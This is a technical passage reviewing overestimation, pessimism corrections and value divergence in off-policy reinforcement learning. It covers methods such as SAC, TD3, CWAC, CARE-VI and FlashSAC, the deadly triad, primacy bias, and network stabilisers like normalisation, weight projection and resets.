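Taking the minimum of two critics can cause what researchers call pessimistic underexploration. Suppose both critics correctly value a familiar action at 10, but value an untried action at 8 and 16 when its true value is 12. The untried action has the higher average estimate (12) but the lower minimum (8). An actor that follows the minimum, as SAC's does, keeps choosing the familiar action, so the buffer gains no data that would bring the two estimates for the untried action closer together.

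Cetin and Celiktutan tested a remedy for poor exploration. Early in training, they trained the actor on a more optimistic value estimate than the one in the critics' targets, then gradually reduced the difference to zero. On 12 control tasks with only camera images as input, the average score after 1.5 million frames was 545 for DrQv2, an established algorithm that uses the minimum of two critics. The score was 620 with an adaptive penalty in place of the minimum, and 640 with the early optimism added. Adding the optimism changed only the estimate the actor was trained to maximize, so it gives cleaner evidence about exploration than changing the penalty does, though the gain is small.

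Gao and colleagues found a similar effect when testing robustness. They added random noise with a mean of +1 to one reward in every 50 and trained SAC on three tasks. The noise lowered SAC's scores on HalfCheetah and Ant but raised its score on Hopper. They suggest that the inflated values encouraged exploration on Hopper, but they did not measure exploration, so this is a guess.

Their comparisons also include a method with the opposite aim, value-improved actor-critic (VIAC), which makes the targets greedier by giving more weight to actions with high estimated values. On six Gym tasks, VIAC's average return was 22 per cent above SAC's, but on Ant its performance declined after 1.5 million steps. On another benchmark, VIAC scored 761 on walker-run and 162 on fish-swim, while Gao and colleagues' pessimistic method scored 547 and 748 respectively.

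Methods that underestimate by similar amounts can perform differently. Chen and colleagues tested three variants of their method on Ant, and all three underestimated by between 139 and 161. The two that used next actions from two actors in their targets returned 5,524 and 5,779. The third, which used one actor's next action at a time, returned 4,444, with a large spread between runs. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to better exploration with two actors.

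### How much pessimism is best?

Özalp's algorithm subtracts β times the estimated spread, and the best β varied widely across the nine tasks on which he tested five values from 0 to 0.5. Subtracting nothing gave the best final score on three tasks, 0.125 was best on four, and the other two did best at 0.375 and 0.5. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the score fell from 266 with no subtraction to −78 with the strongest. A two-legged walking task did best at 0.375, but its harder version did best at 0.125. Özalp suggests that more of the spread in the harder version comes from the environment itself, so penalising it mainly discourages exploration. He calls the choice of β the method's major bottleneck, because for now it takes trial and error on each task.

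Chen and colleagues adjust the correction through a weight υ between 0 and 1. In one version of their method, the target is

y = r + γ · [ υ · min( Q_target,1(s′, a₁), Q_target,2(s′, a₁) ) + (1 − υ) · Q_target,1(s′, a₂) ]

Here a₁ and a₂ are the next actions from two separate actors. For each stored step, a₁ comes from the actor whose action gives the smaller gap between the target and the current estimate. Lowering υ raises the estimates. The best υ was 0.9 on Hopper, 0.8 on Walker2d, 0.5 on Ant and 0 on HalfCheetah. The HalfCheetah result shows only that less underestimation was better, because even at υ = 0 the estimates were 47 too low on average, compared with 238 too low for TD3. Chen and colleagues take the result as a sign that overestimation can help.

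Soffair and Katz made the correction more pessimistic. They kept the minimum and subtracted a further multiple of the spread between the critics, which for two critics amounts to raising TD3's fixed multiplier above 0.5. This raised TD3's HalfCheetah score from 9,600 to 12,500, even though Chen and colleagues had improved on TD3 in the same task by being less pessimistic. The results may conflict because the extra penalty helped by preventing failed runs rather than by improving successful ones. TD3's scores had a standard deviation of 5,700 in Soffair and Katz's experiment, roughly what one failed run out of five would produce, but only 208 in Chen and colleagues'.

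To avoid choosing a value for each task, Cetin and Celiktutan let the algorithm adjust the penalty's multiplier during training. They assume that the critic's estimates for stored actions are right on average, because the actor did not select those actions to exploit the critic's current errors. The algorithm increases the penalty when the targets are higher than these estimates on average and reduces it when they are lower. Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that the assumption may fail with deep networks. If it does, errors in those estimates would distort the adjustment.

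Gao and colleagues' algorithm, Collaborative Weighting Actor-Critic (CWAC), randomly varies the size of the penalty for each target. It subtracts |ε|σ from each critic's estimate, where σ is that critic's estimate of its uncertainty and ε is a new random number drawn from a normal distribution. Some targets therefore carry almost no penalty. CWAC also gives less weight to stored steps with uncertain values. The same settings were used for all 22 tasks. On Walker2d, performance stayed stable with the setting for the size of ε between 0.6 and 1.2, but training became unstable at 1.4.

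*CARE-VI* adjusts the target separately for each next state. It draws several candidate actions and ranks them by the average of two critics minus a multiple of the gap between them. A third critic then helps to choose among the leading candidates and checks the value of the chosen action. The value that enters the target is

V = V_ref + λ · (V_cap − V_ref)

V_ref is the lower of the two critics' estimates for a reference action, and V_cap is the lower of the third critic's estimate and the average of the other two. The weight λ shrinks when the critics' estimates differ widely or the third critic's ranking of the chosen action conflicts with theirs. It returns to zero after a set period of training, which leaves the ordinary target of SAC or TD3. Removing the part that shrinks λ in uncertain cases lowered the average return by 8.7 per cent with SAC but by only 0.6 per cent with TD7, a successor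 to TD3.

| Method | What determines the correction | Tasks and seeds | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, version above | A weight chosen for each task | 4 tasks, 5 seeds | 15 to 45% over TD3 |
| Özalp | A multiplier chosen for each task | 9 tasks, 5 seeds | Higher than SAC on 6 of 9 tasks |
| Soffair and Katz | One extra multiplier for all tasks | 6 tasks, 5 seeds | 18.5% over TD3 and 18.8% over SAC on average, at the best setting |
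| Gao and colleagues | A random penalty with one setting for all tasks | 22 tasks, 10 seeds | 40% over SAC and 33% over TD3 in average return on 6 Gym tasks |
| *CARE-VI* | Agreement between critics in each state | 4 tasks with 3 base algorithms, 3 seeds | 2 to 48% over the base algorithm |

The methods' own developers reported all of these gains and ran the competing algorithms themselves. Chen et al. and Özalp chose their settings on the same tasks they report scores for, while SAC and TD3 had no comparable setting to tune. Gao et al. calculated their 40 per cent gain by averaging raw returns, and nearly half of it comes from HalfCheetah, where returns are largest. On BipedalWalker the gain over SAC was only 2 per cent. *CARE-VI* had the highest average return in all 12 combinations of task and base algorithm, but some of its leads are too small to be reliable with three seeds. With TD7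 on Ant, for example, it scored 8,512 against 8,487 for the next best method, with standard deviations of about 200.

The baselines also vary between papers. SAC's return on Hopper was 2,072 in the *CARE-VI* experiments, 2,552 in Gao and colleagues' and 3,356 in Chen and colleagues', partly because training lengths differed. Percentage gains over SAC therefore can't be compared across papers. The evidence that the correction needs to be adjusted is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of adjusting it.

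The amount of pessimism can also change how a policy behaves near a hazard. Özalp trained policies to move a point across a plane to a target, with a circular danger zone in the way. Each step inside the zone carried a small chance of a penalty of 10, but the direct route through it still gave the best average return. Policies trained with more pessimism (a larger β) tended to go around the zone instead. He used a single seed for each setting, so the result is only an illustration. The detour also depended on the reward penalising the danger. Without that penalty, there would be no reason for a pessimistic critic to assign the detour a higher value.

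## When do learned values diverge?

A penalty on the training targets can offset an error of limited size, but when values diverge, each update makes the error larger, without limit. In the earlier calculation with ten equally good actions, overestimation bias levelled off at 81 in a task where the highest possible return was 100. Diverging estimates in a similar task can exceed a million.

Divergence also has a different cause from overestimation bias, which comes from taking the highest of several noisy estimates. Divergence can happen in a task with a single action, no noise and no rewards, and it can push the learned values down as easily as up.

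### The deadly triad

Learned values can diverge when a learner combines bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation. Function approximation means computing all the value estimates from shared weights, as a neural network does, instead of storing each one separately. Sutton and Barto named the combination the "deadly triad" in their textbook on reinforcement learning.

Learned values can diverge even without a neural network. In Baird's classic 1995 example, a task with six states, each estimate was a weighted sum of fixed features, and the weights grew without bound under repeated Q-learning updates. When estimates are weighted sums like these, they can diverge only if all three parts of the triad are present, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. The survey contrasts Baird's task with TD-Gammon, an early backgammon program that used bootstrapping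 and function approximation but learned from games played by the same policy whose value it was estimating. Deep Q-learning has all three parts, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and so do DDPG, TD3 and SAC.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) published an even smaller example that shows the mechanism. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses it to introduce its experiments. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads back to itself. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The learner has a single weight w and estimates the value of state 1 as w and the value of state 2 as 2w, so both estimates are correct when w = 0.

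Now suppose the learner only ever updates state 1. The target is 0 + γ · 2w, and an update with learning rate α changes w to

w + α(2γw − w) = w · [1 + α(2γ − 1)]

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update multiplies w by 1.098. If w starts at 1, the estimate for state 1 is 1 and its target is 1.98, a gap of 0.98. The update raises w to 1.098. But state 2 shares the weight, so its estimate rises to 2.196 and the target rises to 2.17, which widens the gap to 1.08. After 100 updates, w has grown about 11,500-fold. If w had started at −1, it would have reached about −11,500.

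The same thing happens for any γ above 1/2 and any nonzero starting weight. In an example of this kind, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls zero a repelling equilibrium, because the updates push the weight away from the correct answer even though the learner can represent it perfectly.

On-policy data would prevent the growth. A learner that followed the task's own dynamics would pass through state 1 once, then stay in state 2 and update it repeatedly. Each update of state 2 moves the estimate 2w toward a slightly lower target, 0.99 × 2w, which multiplies w by 0.996. Undoing one update of state 1 therefore takes 24 updates of state 2, and on-policy data would provide many more. Updating the two states equally often is not enough, because each pair of updates still multiplies w by about 1.094.

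Removing either of the other two parts also stops the growth. If the values were stored in a table, raising the estimate for state 1 would not change the estimate for state 2, so the target would stay the same. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return of 0, and every update would shrink w.

A target network only slows the divergence. If the learner keeps each old copy of w long enough for the estimate to reach its target, w grows by a factor of 1.98 at each refresh. Adding a second learned weight, u, helps more. When van Hasselt and colleagues changed the two estimates to w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), the values first grew and then returned to 0.

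### How often deep Q-networks diverge

A neural network has far more than two weights, so the example doesn't show how often divergence happens in practice. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on 57 Atari games with variants of DQN. They combined four kinds of target, three lengths of return, four network sizes and seven schemes for choosing which stored steps to replay, which gave 336 settings per game. They trained each setting three times, for about 20 million frames per run.

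They clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in absolute value. If any estimate passed that limit, they counted the run as soft divergence. The values a player can realistically obtain are much smaller, so a run could overestimate badly and still not be counted.

Soft divergence was common, but no run produced values too large for the computer to represent. With ordinary Q-learning targets, 61 per cent of runs diverged softly. The rate fell to 33 per cent when the target network chose the next action and the current network valued it, which reduces overestimation but still lets the target change with every update. The rate was about 10 per cent with double Q-learning, which reverses the two networks' roles. Overestimation and bootstrapping from the network being updated therefore both seem to contribute to divergence.

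The other settings mattered as well.

| Change in setting | Targets | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 steps of real reward before bootstrapping | Q-learning | 94% to 21% |
| From a small to a larger network | Q-learning | 53% to 67% |
| From uniform to strongly prioritised replay | Q-learning | 52% to 77% |
| From uniform to strongly prioritised replay | Double Q-learning | 2% to 23% |

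A 10-step target adds ten real rewards to an estimate multiplied by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, instead of 0.99, so errors fade faster from one backup to the next. Prioritised replay has the opposite effect because it changes how often the learner updates each state, as in the two-state example, where the updates neglected state 2. A standard correction makes smaller updates for steps that are replayed too often. Without it, the rate was up to 10 percentage points higher.

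The results contradicted the researchers' prediction that a larger network would behave more like a table and diverge less. With double Q-learning, network size made little difference to how often values diverged.

These percentages are averages over many deliberately extreme settings, so they don't estimate how often learned values would diverge in a typical project. They are more useful for comparing settings.

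Value estimates often rose above a million early in training but usually fell back below 100, as in the two-state example with the extra weight. An engineer who knows the largest possible reward can calculate the limit on values for any task and check the critic's estimates against it. Passing this check at the end of training does not show that the estimates were reasonable throughout.

Runs with soft divergence tended to score worse, but the relationship was loose. Some Q-learning runs had value estimates of around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, presumably because the critic continued to rank the actions correctly. The best-scoring configuration used ordinary Q-learning targets, 10-step returns, a large network and uniform replay.

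### How one update changes other values

In the two-state example, the trouble came from a weight that both estimates shared. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, extended this explanation to neural networks. For a small learning rate α, one average update changes the full list of Q-values approximately as follows:

new Q = Q + α · K · D · (target − Q)

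D contains each state-action pair's share of the training data, which is where off-policy learning enters. The bracket holds the bootstrapped errors. K, the neural tangent kernel, describes the effect of function approximation. Each entry of K measures how strongly an update for one state-action pair moves the estimate for another. To compute it, multiply the two estimates' sensitivities to each weight and add up the products. In the two-state example the sensitivities are 1 and 2, so an update that moves the estimate for state 1 moves the estimate for state 2 by twice as much.

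With a table, K has no entries that link different pairs. If the data also cover every pair, the update is a contraction, which means that it always brings two different sets of estimates closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Repeating a contraction leads to the same final values from any starting point. A network links the pairs, and the update may stop being a contraction. For constant K, Achiam and colleagues proved that it remains one if the learning rate is small enough and, for every pair i,

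(1 + γ) · sum over j ≠ i of |K(i, j)| · D(j) ≤ (1 − γ) · K(i, i) · D(i)

The left side measures how much updates for all other pairs affect pair i, and the right side measures the effect of pair i's own updates. At γ = 0.99, the condition limits the effect of the other pairs to 1/199 of pair i's own, or about half a per cent. Real networks are very unlikely to meet this condition, yet many train successfully. The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, and Achiam and colleagues acknowledged that it is too strict to explain why these methods usually work.

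They also described how missing data can start a feedback loop. Suppose no record shows a car accelerating near a wall. With a table, the estimate for that action would stay at its starting value, even if that value was wrong. With a network, updates for other actions can raise the estimate. If a target then uses the raised estimate, the estimates for earlier actions increase, which raises the estimate for the missing action again.

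To test their theory, Achiam and colleagues built an algorithm that cancels the spillover among the stored steps in each batch. It learned several simulated walking tasks without a target network or a second critic. With ReLU units, the most common type, it still diverged occasionally until they lowered the learning rate, which reduced performance somewhat. ReLU networks also tended to have the most spillover in measurements made before training. Both results fit the theory, but the algorithm does not address actions that are missing from the batch.

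The theory is also only approximate. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) notes that most analyses of this kernel make assumptions that do not fit the usual way of training in reinforcement learning. For example, the data keep changing as the learner collects more.

### Many updates on little data

Collecting experience on a robot is slow, so engineers often raise the update-to-data ratio to learn more from each step. If they raise it too far, learning can fail. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attributed this failure to the primacy bias, which they defined as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning.

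In its most extreme test, "The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" trained SAC to make a simulated four-legged robot run. The learner collected 100 steps of experience, made 100,000 updates on them and then returned to the normal ratio of one update per step. It had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

A second experiment ruled out bad data as the explanation. SAC with nine updates per step performed poorly on the same task, but when Nikishin and colleagues gave its replay buffer to a learner with fresh networks, the new learner improved quickly and approached the best possible performance. The original learner had therefore collected enough useful experience but could no longer learn from it.

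They also saw values diverge when they trained a simulated robot to stand. In one run, the critic's estimates stayed far too high for hundreds of thousands of steps. They treated this as one of several failures that restarting the networks could fix.

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* that divergence explains much of the primacy bias. They repeated the extreme test on a simpler task, in which a simulated finger spins an object. They collected 1,000 steps and made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them. The value estimates began at a sensible level and then grew by orders of magnitude. More updates led to larger values and a slower start afterwards, though most learners eventually recovered.

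The values were far too high even for the state-action pairs in the buffer. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this, because an overfitted critic should be accurate on the data it has memorised. SAC already used the lower of two critics in its targets, and the values still grew. Hussing and colleagues therefore consider this kind of divergence a failure of optimization, separate from overestimation bias.

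The suspected trigger for the growth in learned values was overestimation of actions missing from the replay buffer. Training the actor to stay close to recorded actions during the 100,000 updates made the values grow much less, but they still grew too much.

The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights, appeared to amplify the problem. Most learners use Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight. One averages recent gradients, the directions in which the weight should move, and is the ordinary form of momentum. The other averages the squared gradients and scales the size of each step. Hussing and colleagues compared three optimizers, in networks whose units gave more stable results than ReLU:

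- Adam, which uses both averages, diverged.
- RMSProp, which uses only the squared gradients, diverged even more.
- Gradient descent with ordinary momentum almost completely avoided divergence.

The scaling of the steps therefore looks more harmful than ordinary momentum. The researchers call this evidence preliminary and warn that values can take prohibitively long to converge without an optimizer like Adam, so plain gradient descent may have avoided divergence partly by moving more slowly.

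These tests are artificial, since nobody would make 100,000 updates on 1,000 steps in practice. But Hussing and colleagues found similar growth in normal training, at 32 updates per step, while training a simulated humanoid to run. The five runs diverged at different times, some late in training. In other tasks the values diverged even at one update per step, especially where early rewards were small and uninformative.

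Changing the critic's architecture to keep its activations small eliminated the divergence in the artificial test, and learning started at once. Resetting the actor still improved results at 32 updates per step, so divergence is probably not the only cause of the primacy bias.

A high ratio of updates to steps does not always lead to divergence. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained critics that were much wider than usual and had no normalisation, because this design often diverges. They stopped a run when the average size of the critic's value estimates exceeded a million or its training error exceeded 100 million. With four updates per step, they stopped 31 of 64 Walker2d runs within 80,000 steps, although the runs differed only in their seeds. They stopped 11 of 32 runs on Ant and none of the 40 on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Humanoid.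 On Walker2d, networks of ordinary width kept their values bounded even at 16 updates per step, at least for the 40,000 steps of that test.

On Walker2d, the estimates were still climbing in 30 of the 33 runs that survived the 80,000 steps, so surviving did not mean that a run was stable.

Bu and colleagues measured how fast the estimates grew between steps 5,000 and 15,000, and used this early growth rate to predict which of two runs they would have to stop first. The prediction was right for about 78 per cent of pairs on Walker2d and 98 per cent on Ant. In the Walker2d runs that later failed, the estimates typically grew more than a hundredfold after step 15,000. The share of inactive units in the critic, which engineers often monitor as a sign of trouble, was not a useful predictor. On HalfCheetah, critics with over three quarters of their units inactive kept learning.

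### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner trains on a fixed dataset and never acts in the environment. The update-to-data ratio therefore rises throughout training, and the learner cannot try an overrated action and discover the mistake.

Suppose the records come from a cautious driver who never used full throttle. To compute a target, the learner needs the value of the next action its own policy would take. No record shows what full throttle leads to, so the critic can only extrapolate its value from other actions. If the critic overestimates that value, the policy may choose full throttle, and the error enters the target. Bootstrapping then passes the error back to actions the driver did take.

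Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, worked out when such errors grow without limit. They call the mechanism self-excitation. Let x be a recorded state-action pair, and let x* be the next state together with the action that the policy would choose there. An update for x moves its own estimate in proportion to K(x, x). It also moves the estimate for x* in proportion to K(x*, x), and the target by γ times as much. The target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it if

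γ · K(x*, x) > K(x, x)

In the two-state example, K(x, x) is 1 and K(x*, x) is 2, so the condition becomes 2γ > 1, the same threshold as before. A dataset with many records has a matrix in place of the two numbers:

A = γ · K(X*, X) − K(X, X)

The values diverge if the largest eigenvalue of A is above 0, because each update then enlarges some combination of the errors. This result assumes that the policy's actions and the pattern of spillover have stabilized. Yue and colleagues observed both effects in their experiments but could not explain why they occur.

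The condition predicted the outcome well in tests on a standard collection of recorded robot data. Raising γ increased the eigenvalue, and in the runs where it was positive, the learned values grew past a million. In one run with plain gradient descent, the researchers used updates 450 to 500 to predict that the values would become infinite at update 605, and training broke down there. Under Adam, the theory predicts that the estimates of a three-layer network grow more slowly, as the cube of the number of updates, and the measured growth followed this pattern.

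In this theory, the optimizer affects only how fast values grow, and the condition for divergence is the same for both optimizers. Gradient descent hardly diverged in Hussing and colleagues' comparison, which seems to conflict with the theory, but their test may have been too short to show slow growth. *AdamO* (2026) gives a related condition that takes the learning rate into account. Values explode when repeated updates multiply some part of the error by a factor above 1, like the 1.098 in the two-state example.

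Self-excitation requires an update to change the missing action's value more than the recorded action's. This happens easily in a ReLU network because its output is almost linear far from the data. In a very wide network with two inputs, Yue and colleagues found that a change in the estimate at the point (0.1, 0.2) produced a change about 4.5 times as large at (4, 4). Actions at the limits of the allowed range therefore tend to get inflated values, and in Yue and colleagues' experiments the policy moved to those limits as the values diverged. A task policy trained this way would probably propose extreme commands, such as full throttle or full steering lock.

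Sparse data make the problem worse. Many popular datasets contain complete episodes, so each next state also starts another record, and training on that record corrects its value. Yue and colleagues removed this protection by keeping only a random 10 or 1 per cent of the individual steps, much as state 2 loses its corrections when the learner updates only state 1. All the algorithms they tested scored much lower, and at 1 per cent the values diverged in every one, including those that penalise uncertain values or keep the policy close to the recorded actions.

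Keeping the policy close to the data can also hurt performance. In a task where a four-legged robot must find its way through a large maze, a weak constraint gave decent results at first, but then the values diverged and the score fell to zero. A strong constraint prevented divergence, but the policy copied the poor routes in the data and never got out of the maze.

Yue and colleagues' analysis omits slowly updated target networks, which most practical algorithms use. It also does not cover learners that keep collecting experience, because it assumes that the pattern of spillover has settled, and new data keep changing that pattern.

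## What keeps training stable in current methods?

Most current methods prevent divergence by rescaling the critic's activations, fixing the norm of its weights and confining its value estimates to a set range. Some also periodically reset the networks. These measures change the network itself, whereas second critics and ensembles correct the target it is trained on. Several of them also address plasticity loss, which can stop a critic from learning even when its values stay within bounds.

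### Plasticity loss

Plasticity loss is a decline in a network's ability to fit new data as training goes on. It is a particular problem in reinforcement learning because the critic's targets change as the policy changes. One cause occurs in ReLU units, which output 0 whenever their input is negative. If training makes a unit's input negative for every stored step, its output and the gradient for its own weights are always 0, so those weights stop learning.

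Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure plasticity directly. They take the network's current predictions for a set of inputs and add a random offset between −1 and 1 to each. They then see how far a fixed number of training steps can reduce the gap:

plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

If the squared error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. A network that can't reduce the error at all scores 0.

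*Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) compared remedies for these problems by building over 60 off-policy agents and testing them on 14 tasks from two benchmarks. General network regularisation, meaning techniques that constrain any neural network, often helped more than remedies designed for overestimation. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite the study as evidence that layer normalisation and periodic resets work particularly well on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robot tasks.

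One likely reason is that taking the lower of two critics' estimates can't remove an error they share, whereas limiting how far a network can extrapolate reduces the error in both. But we can't tell from scores alone which failure a technique fixed, because normalising a network affects several of them at once.

### Normalising the critic's activations

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, for each input separately. This limits extrapolation, whereas in an ordinary ReLU network the value estimate can keep rising as an action moves away from the data. Suppose the last hidden layer has 256 units, with layer normalisation just before the ReLU. The normalised activation vector has a length (the square root of the sum of squares) of √256 = 16, and the ReLU can only shorten it. The estimate is a weighted sum of the resulting activations,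 so it can't exceed 16 times the length of the output weight vector, whatever the action.

The output weights can still grow during training. If their length rises from 10 to 1,000, the limit on the estimate rises from 160 to 16,000. Layer normalisation therefore makes divergence less likely but does not rule it out. In Bordne and Biedenkapp's experiments, it mainly prevented divergence, and the critic still lost some plasticity.

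Batch normalisation rescales each activation using its mean and standard deviation across a batch of stored steps. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses it because the replay buffer mixes data from many versions of the policy. As that mixture changes, the inputs to a layer drift, and batch normalisation keeps them in the range where ReLU units respond.

Normalizing each batch by its own mean and standard deviation complicates bootstrapping, because the critic evaluates current actions for its estimates and next actions for its targets. Suppose one activation averages 2 in the batch of current actions and 4 in the batch of next actions, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A raw activation of 4 becomes 2 in the first batch and 0 in the second, so the critic could give the same state and action two different values. FlashSAC avoids this by passing both sets of actions through the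 network in a single batch.

Batch normalisation does little to limit the activations that an unusual input produces. An activation 30 standard deviations above the batch average is still 30 standard deviations above it after rescaling. FlashSAC therefore also divides each input's activations by their root mean square after the last block of layers, so that no single input can produce an extreme set of features.

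### Limiting weights, rewards and estimates

Projecting the weights to a fixed length stops the growth that layer normalisation permits. After each update, the algorithm divides every weight vector by its length, which makes the length 1 again. If an update changes (0.6, 0.8) to (0.9, 1.2), the projection restores the original weights, because only their length has changed. An update that changes their direction still has an effect. Kim and colleagues use projection because large weights make value estimates more variable and amplify errors through bootstrapping.

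Fixing the size of the weights doesn't make the value estimates correct. In the earlier two-state example, holding the weight at 1 would stop the growth but leave the estimates at 1 and 2, although both true values are 0. A real network has many weights and can usually find a better direction for them, but it still learns from bootstrapped targets that may be wrong.

Reward scaling keeps returns at a similar size across tasks. Otherwise, a task with returns in the thousands would produce much larger errors and gradients than one with returns below 1. FlashSAC divides each reward by

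max( standard deviation of returns, largest return so far / 5 )

where "largest" ignores the sign. If the standard deviation is 40 and the largest return is 300, the divisor is max(40, 60) = 60, and a return of 300 becomes 5. Overestimation remains, since scaling shrinks the true values and the errors in proportion. The divisor can also move. If the robot finds a way to earn 600, the divisor rises to 120, the correct scaled values of all familiar actions halve, and the critic has to learn them again.

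The limit of 5 matters because FlashSAC's critic predicts a probability for each of 101 fixed values, or bins, spaced 0.1 apart from −5 to 5. The Q-value is their probability-weighted average. To compute a target, the algorithm shifts each bin value z to r + γz and divides its probability between the two nearest bins. With a reward of 0.06 and γ = 0.99, the bin at 2.0 moves to 2.04, so 60 per cent of its probability goes to 2.0 and 40 per cent to 2.1.

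The critic then trains on the difference between the predicted and target probabilities. The gradient for each bin's score can't exceed 1 in size, however wrong the estimate is, whereas the gradient of a squared error grows with the error, so one noisy target distorts the critic less. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite an earlier comparison on Atari games in which this kind of training beat squared error only when the actions were noisy.

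Fixed bins keep value estimates from diverging without limit, since an average of numbers between −5 and 5 stays in that range. The critic can still overestimate within the range, for example by assigning 4 to an action whose true scaled value is 1. If bootstrapping pushes most estimates towards 5, the critic can barely rank actions, and the actor gets almost no gradient. Comparing the estimates with the largest possible return may miss this failure, so an engineer would need to check whether they cluster near the top bin.

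### Restarting the networks

A periodic reset replaces the actor and critics with newly initialised networks but keeps the replay buffer. Bordne and Biedenkapp reset their networks every 200,000 steps and also cleared the optimizer's running averages. A reset restores plasticity and removes the networks' inflated values and the effects of primacy bias. The new networks can learn quickly from the full buffer, as in Nikishin and colleagues' experiment.

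A reset does not change how targets are computed, so the new critic can diverge just as the old one did. It also discards the trained policy, and the new actor's first actions are close to random. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but it is dangerous on a physical robot that keeps learning as it works.

### SimbaV2 and FlashSAC

Hojoon Lee and colleagues introduced SimbaV2 in 2025 as a network design that would let critics grow larger without becoming unstable. Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, describe how its critic works:

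1. It rescales the state and action using running statistics, appends a constant and scales the whole vector to length 1. The constant preserves information about size. Without it, (1, 2) and (2, 4) would become the same vector.
2. It passes the vector through a series of blocks. Each block computes a new vector of length 1, blends it with the block's input and scales the blend to length 1.
3. It converts the final vector into probabilities for 101 bins from −5 to 5.
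4. After each update, it projects the weight vectors back to length 1.

Several of the same researchers developed FlashSAC, which appeared in April 2026. It keeps the weight projection and the bins, replaces the feature scaling with batch normalisation and a final root-mean-square step, and changes the balance between data and updates:

1. It runs 1,024 copies of the simulated robot in parallel and stores a step from each. The buffer holds up to 10 million steps, ten times the usual number, so rare experiences stay in it longer.
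2. It then makes two updates, each on a batch of 2,048 stored steps. The targets still use the lower of two critics.
3. The networks have about 2.5 million weights in six layers, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 million in two or three layers for standard methods.

A run of 50 million steps therefore has only about 98,000 updates, and the algorithm uses each stored step about four times on average. A learner that makes one update per step on batches of 256 uses each stored step about 256 times. With fewer updates, errors have fewer opportunities to spread through bootstrapping, and larger batches and networks make each update more effective.

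Kim and colleagues tested FlashSAC on more than 60 tasks in 10 simulators. The first group had 25 tasks in fast parallel simulators. FlashSAC and FastTD3, a version of TD3 built for speed, each trained for 50 million steps. PPO trained for 200 million steps, which took about three times as much compute as FlashSAC. FlashSAC scored slightly higher than PPO on tasks with grippers and four-legged robots, and much higher on tasks with humanoids and robot hands. FastTD3 often failed or did poorly on tasks that FlashSAC learned. The baselines used settings tuned for each task, while FlashSAC used one configuration and changed only the discount factor.

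The second group had about 40 tasks with a single simulated robot, where data arrive slowly. On these tasks, FlashSAC made one update per step on batches of 512, so it reused each stored step hundreds of times. It still did better than PPO, SimbaV2 and three other methods on the representative tasks. This is evidence that the limits inside the network also matter, because infrequent updates can't explain the result.

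In an ablation on four tasks, Kim and colleagues started with a plain network and added one component at a time: residual connections (which add a block's input to its output), batch normalisation, the root-mean-square step, the bins together with reward scaling, and weight projection. Scores improved, and the sizes of the weights, activations and gradients stayed bounded. Weight projection brought only a modest gain, but they kept it because it helps when data are limited. The order may affect these results, since each component was added to a network that already contained the earlier ones. Some of FlashSAC's advantage also comes from exploration. It repeats the same random disturbance for several consecutive steps, and without this repetition it learned more slowly and scored lower.

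Kim and colleagues also trained a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, and ran it on the real robot. FlashSAC needed about 20 minutes of simulated training to walk stably on flat ground, compared with about 3 hours for PPO. To climb stairs, FlashSAC needed about 4 hours and PPO nearly 20. The two methods used different reward weights, so these times aren't entirely comparable. For example, the penalty for abrupt changes of action was 50 times larger for FlashSAC, and only PPO had a penalty of 200 for an episode that ended early.

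### When the constraints hold learning back

*WarpSAC* (August 2026) starts from FlashSAC and removes some of its stabilisers. Wu, Tang and colleagues argue that methods such as weight projection suit learners with little data, whose critics must extrapolate to many untried actions. When thousands of simulated robots supply varied data, the constraints these methods impose may stop the critic from fitting that data.

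They tested three changes separately. The first makes the learner replay recent steps more often, giving each stored step the weight

max( 0.1, 1 − age / T )

For a single simulated robot, T is 80,000 steps, so the learner samples a step from 40,000 steps ago half as often as a new one. Sampling recent steps more often brings the training data closer to what the current policy would collect, which weakens the off-policy part of the deadly triad. The second change switches off weight projection, and the third replaces the two critics with one.

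Favouring recent steps helped in both settings, especially in small networks. On a task where a simulated humanoid learns to run, it raised the score of a one-block network from 210 to 467. Weight projection generally helped with a single robot, although removing it slightly raised the score on one of the four representative tasks. With 1,024 robots, removing it usually made little difference or improved the results, most clearly in small networks.

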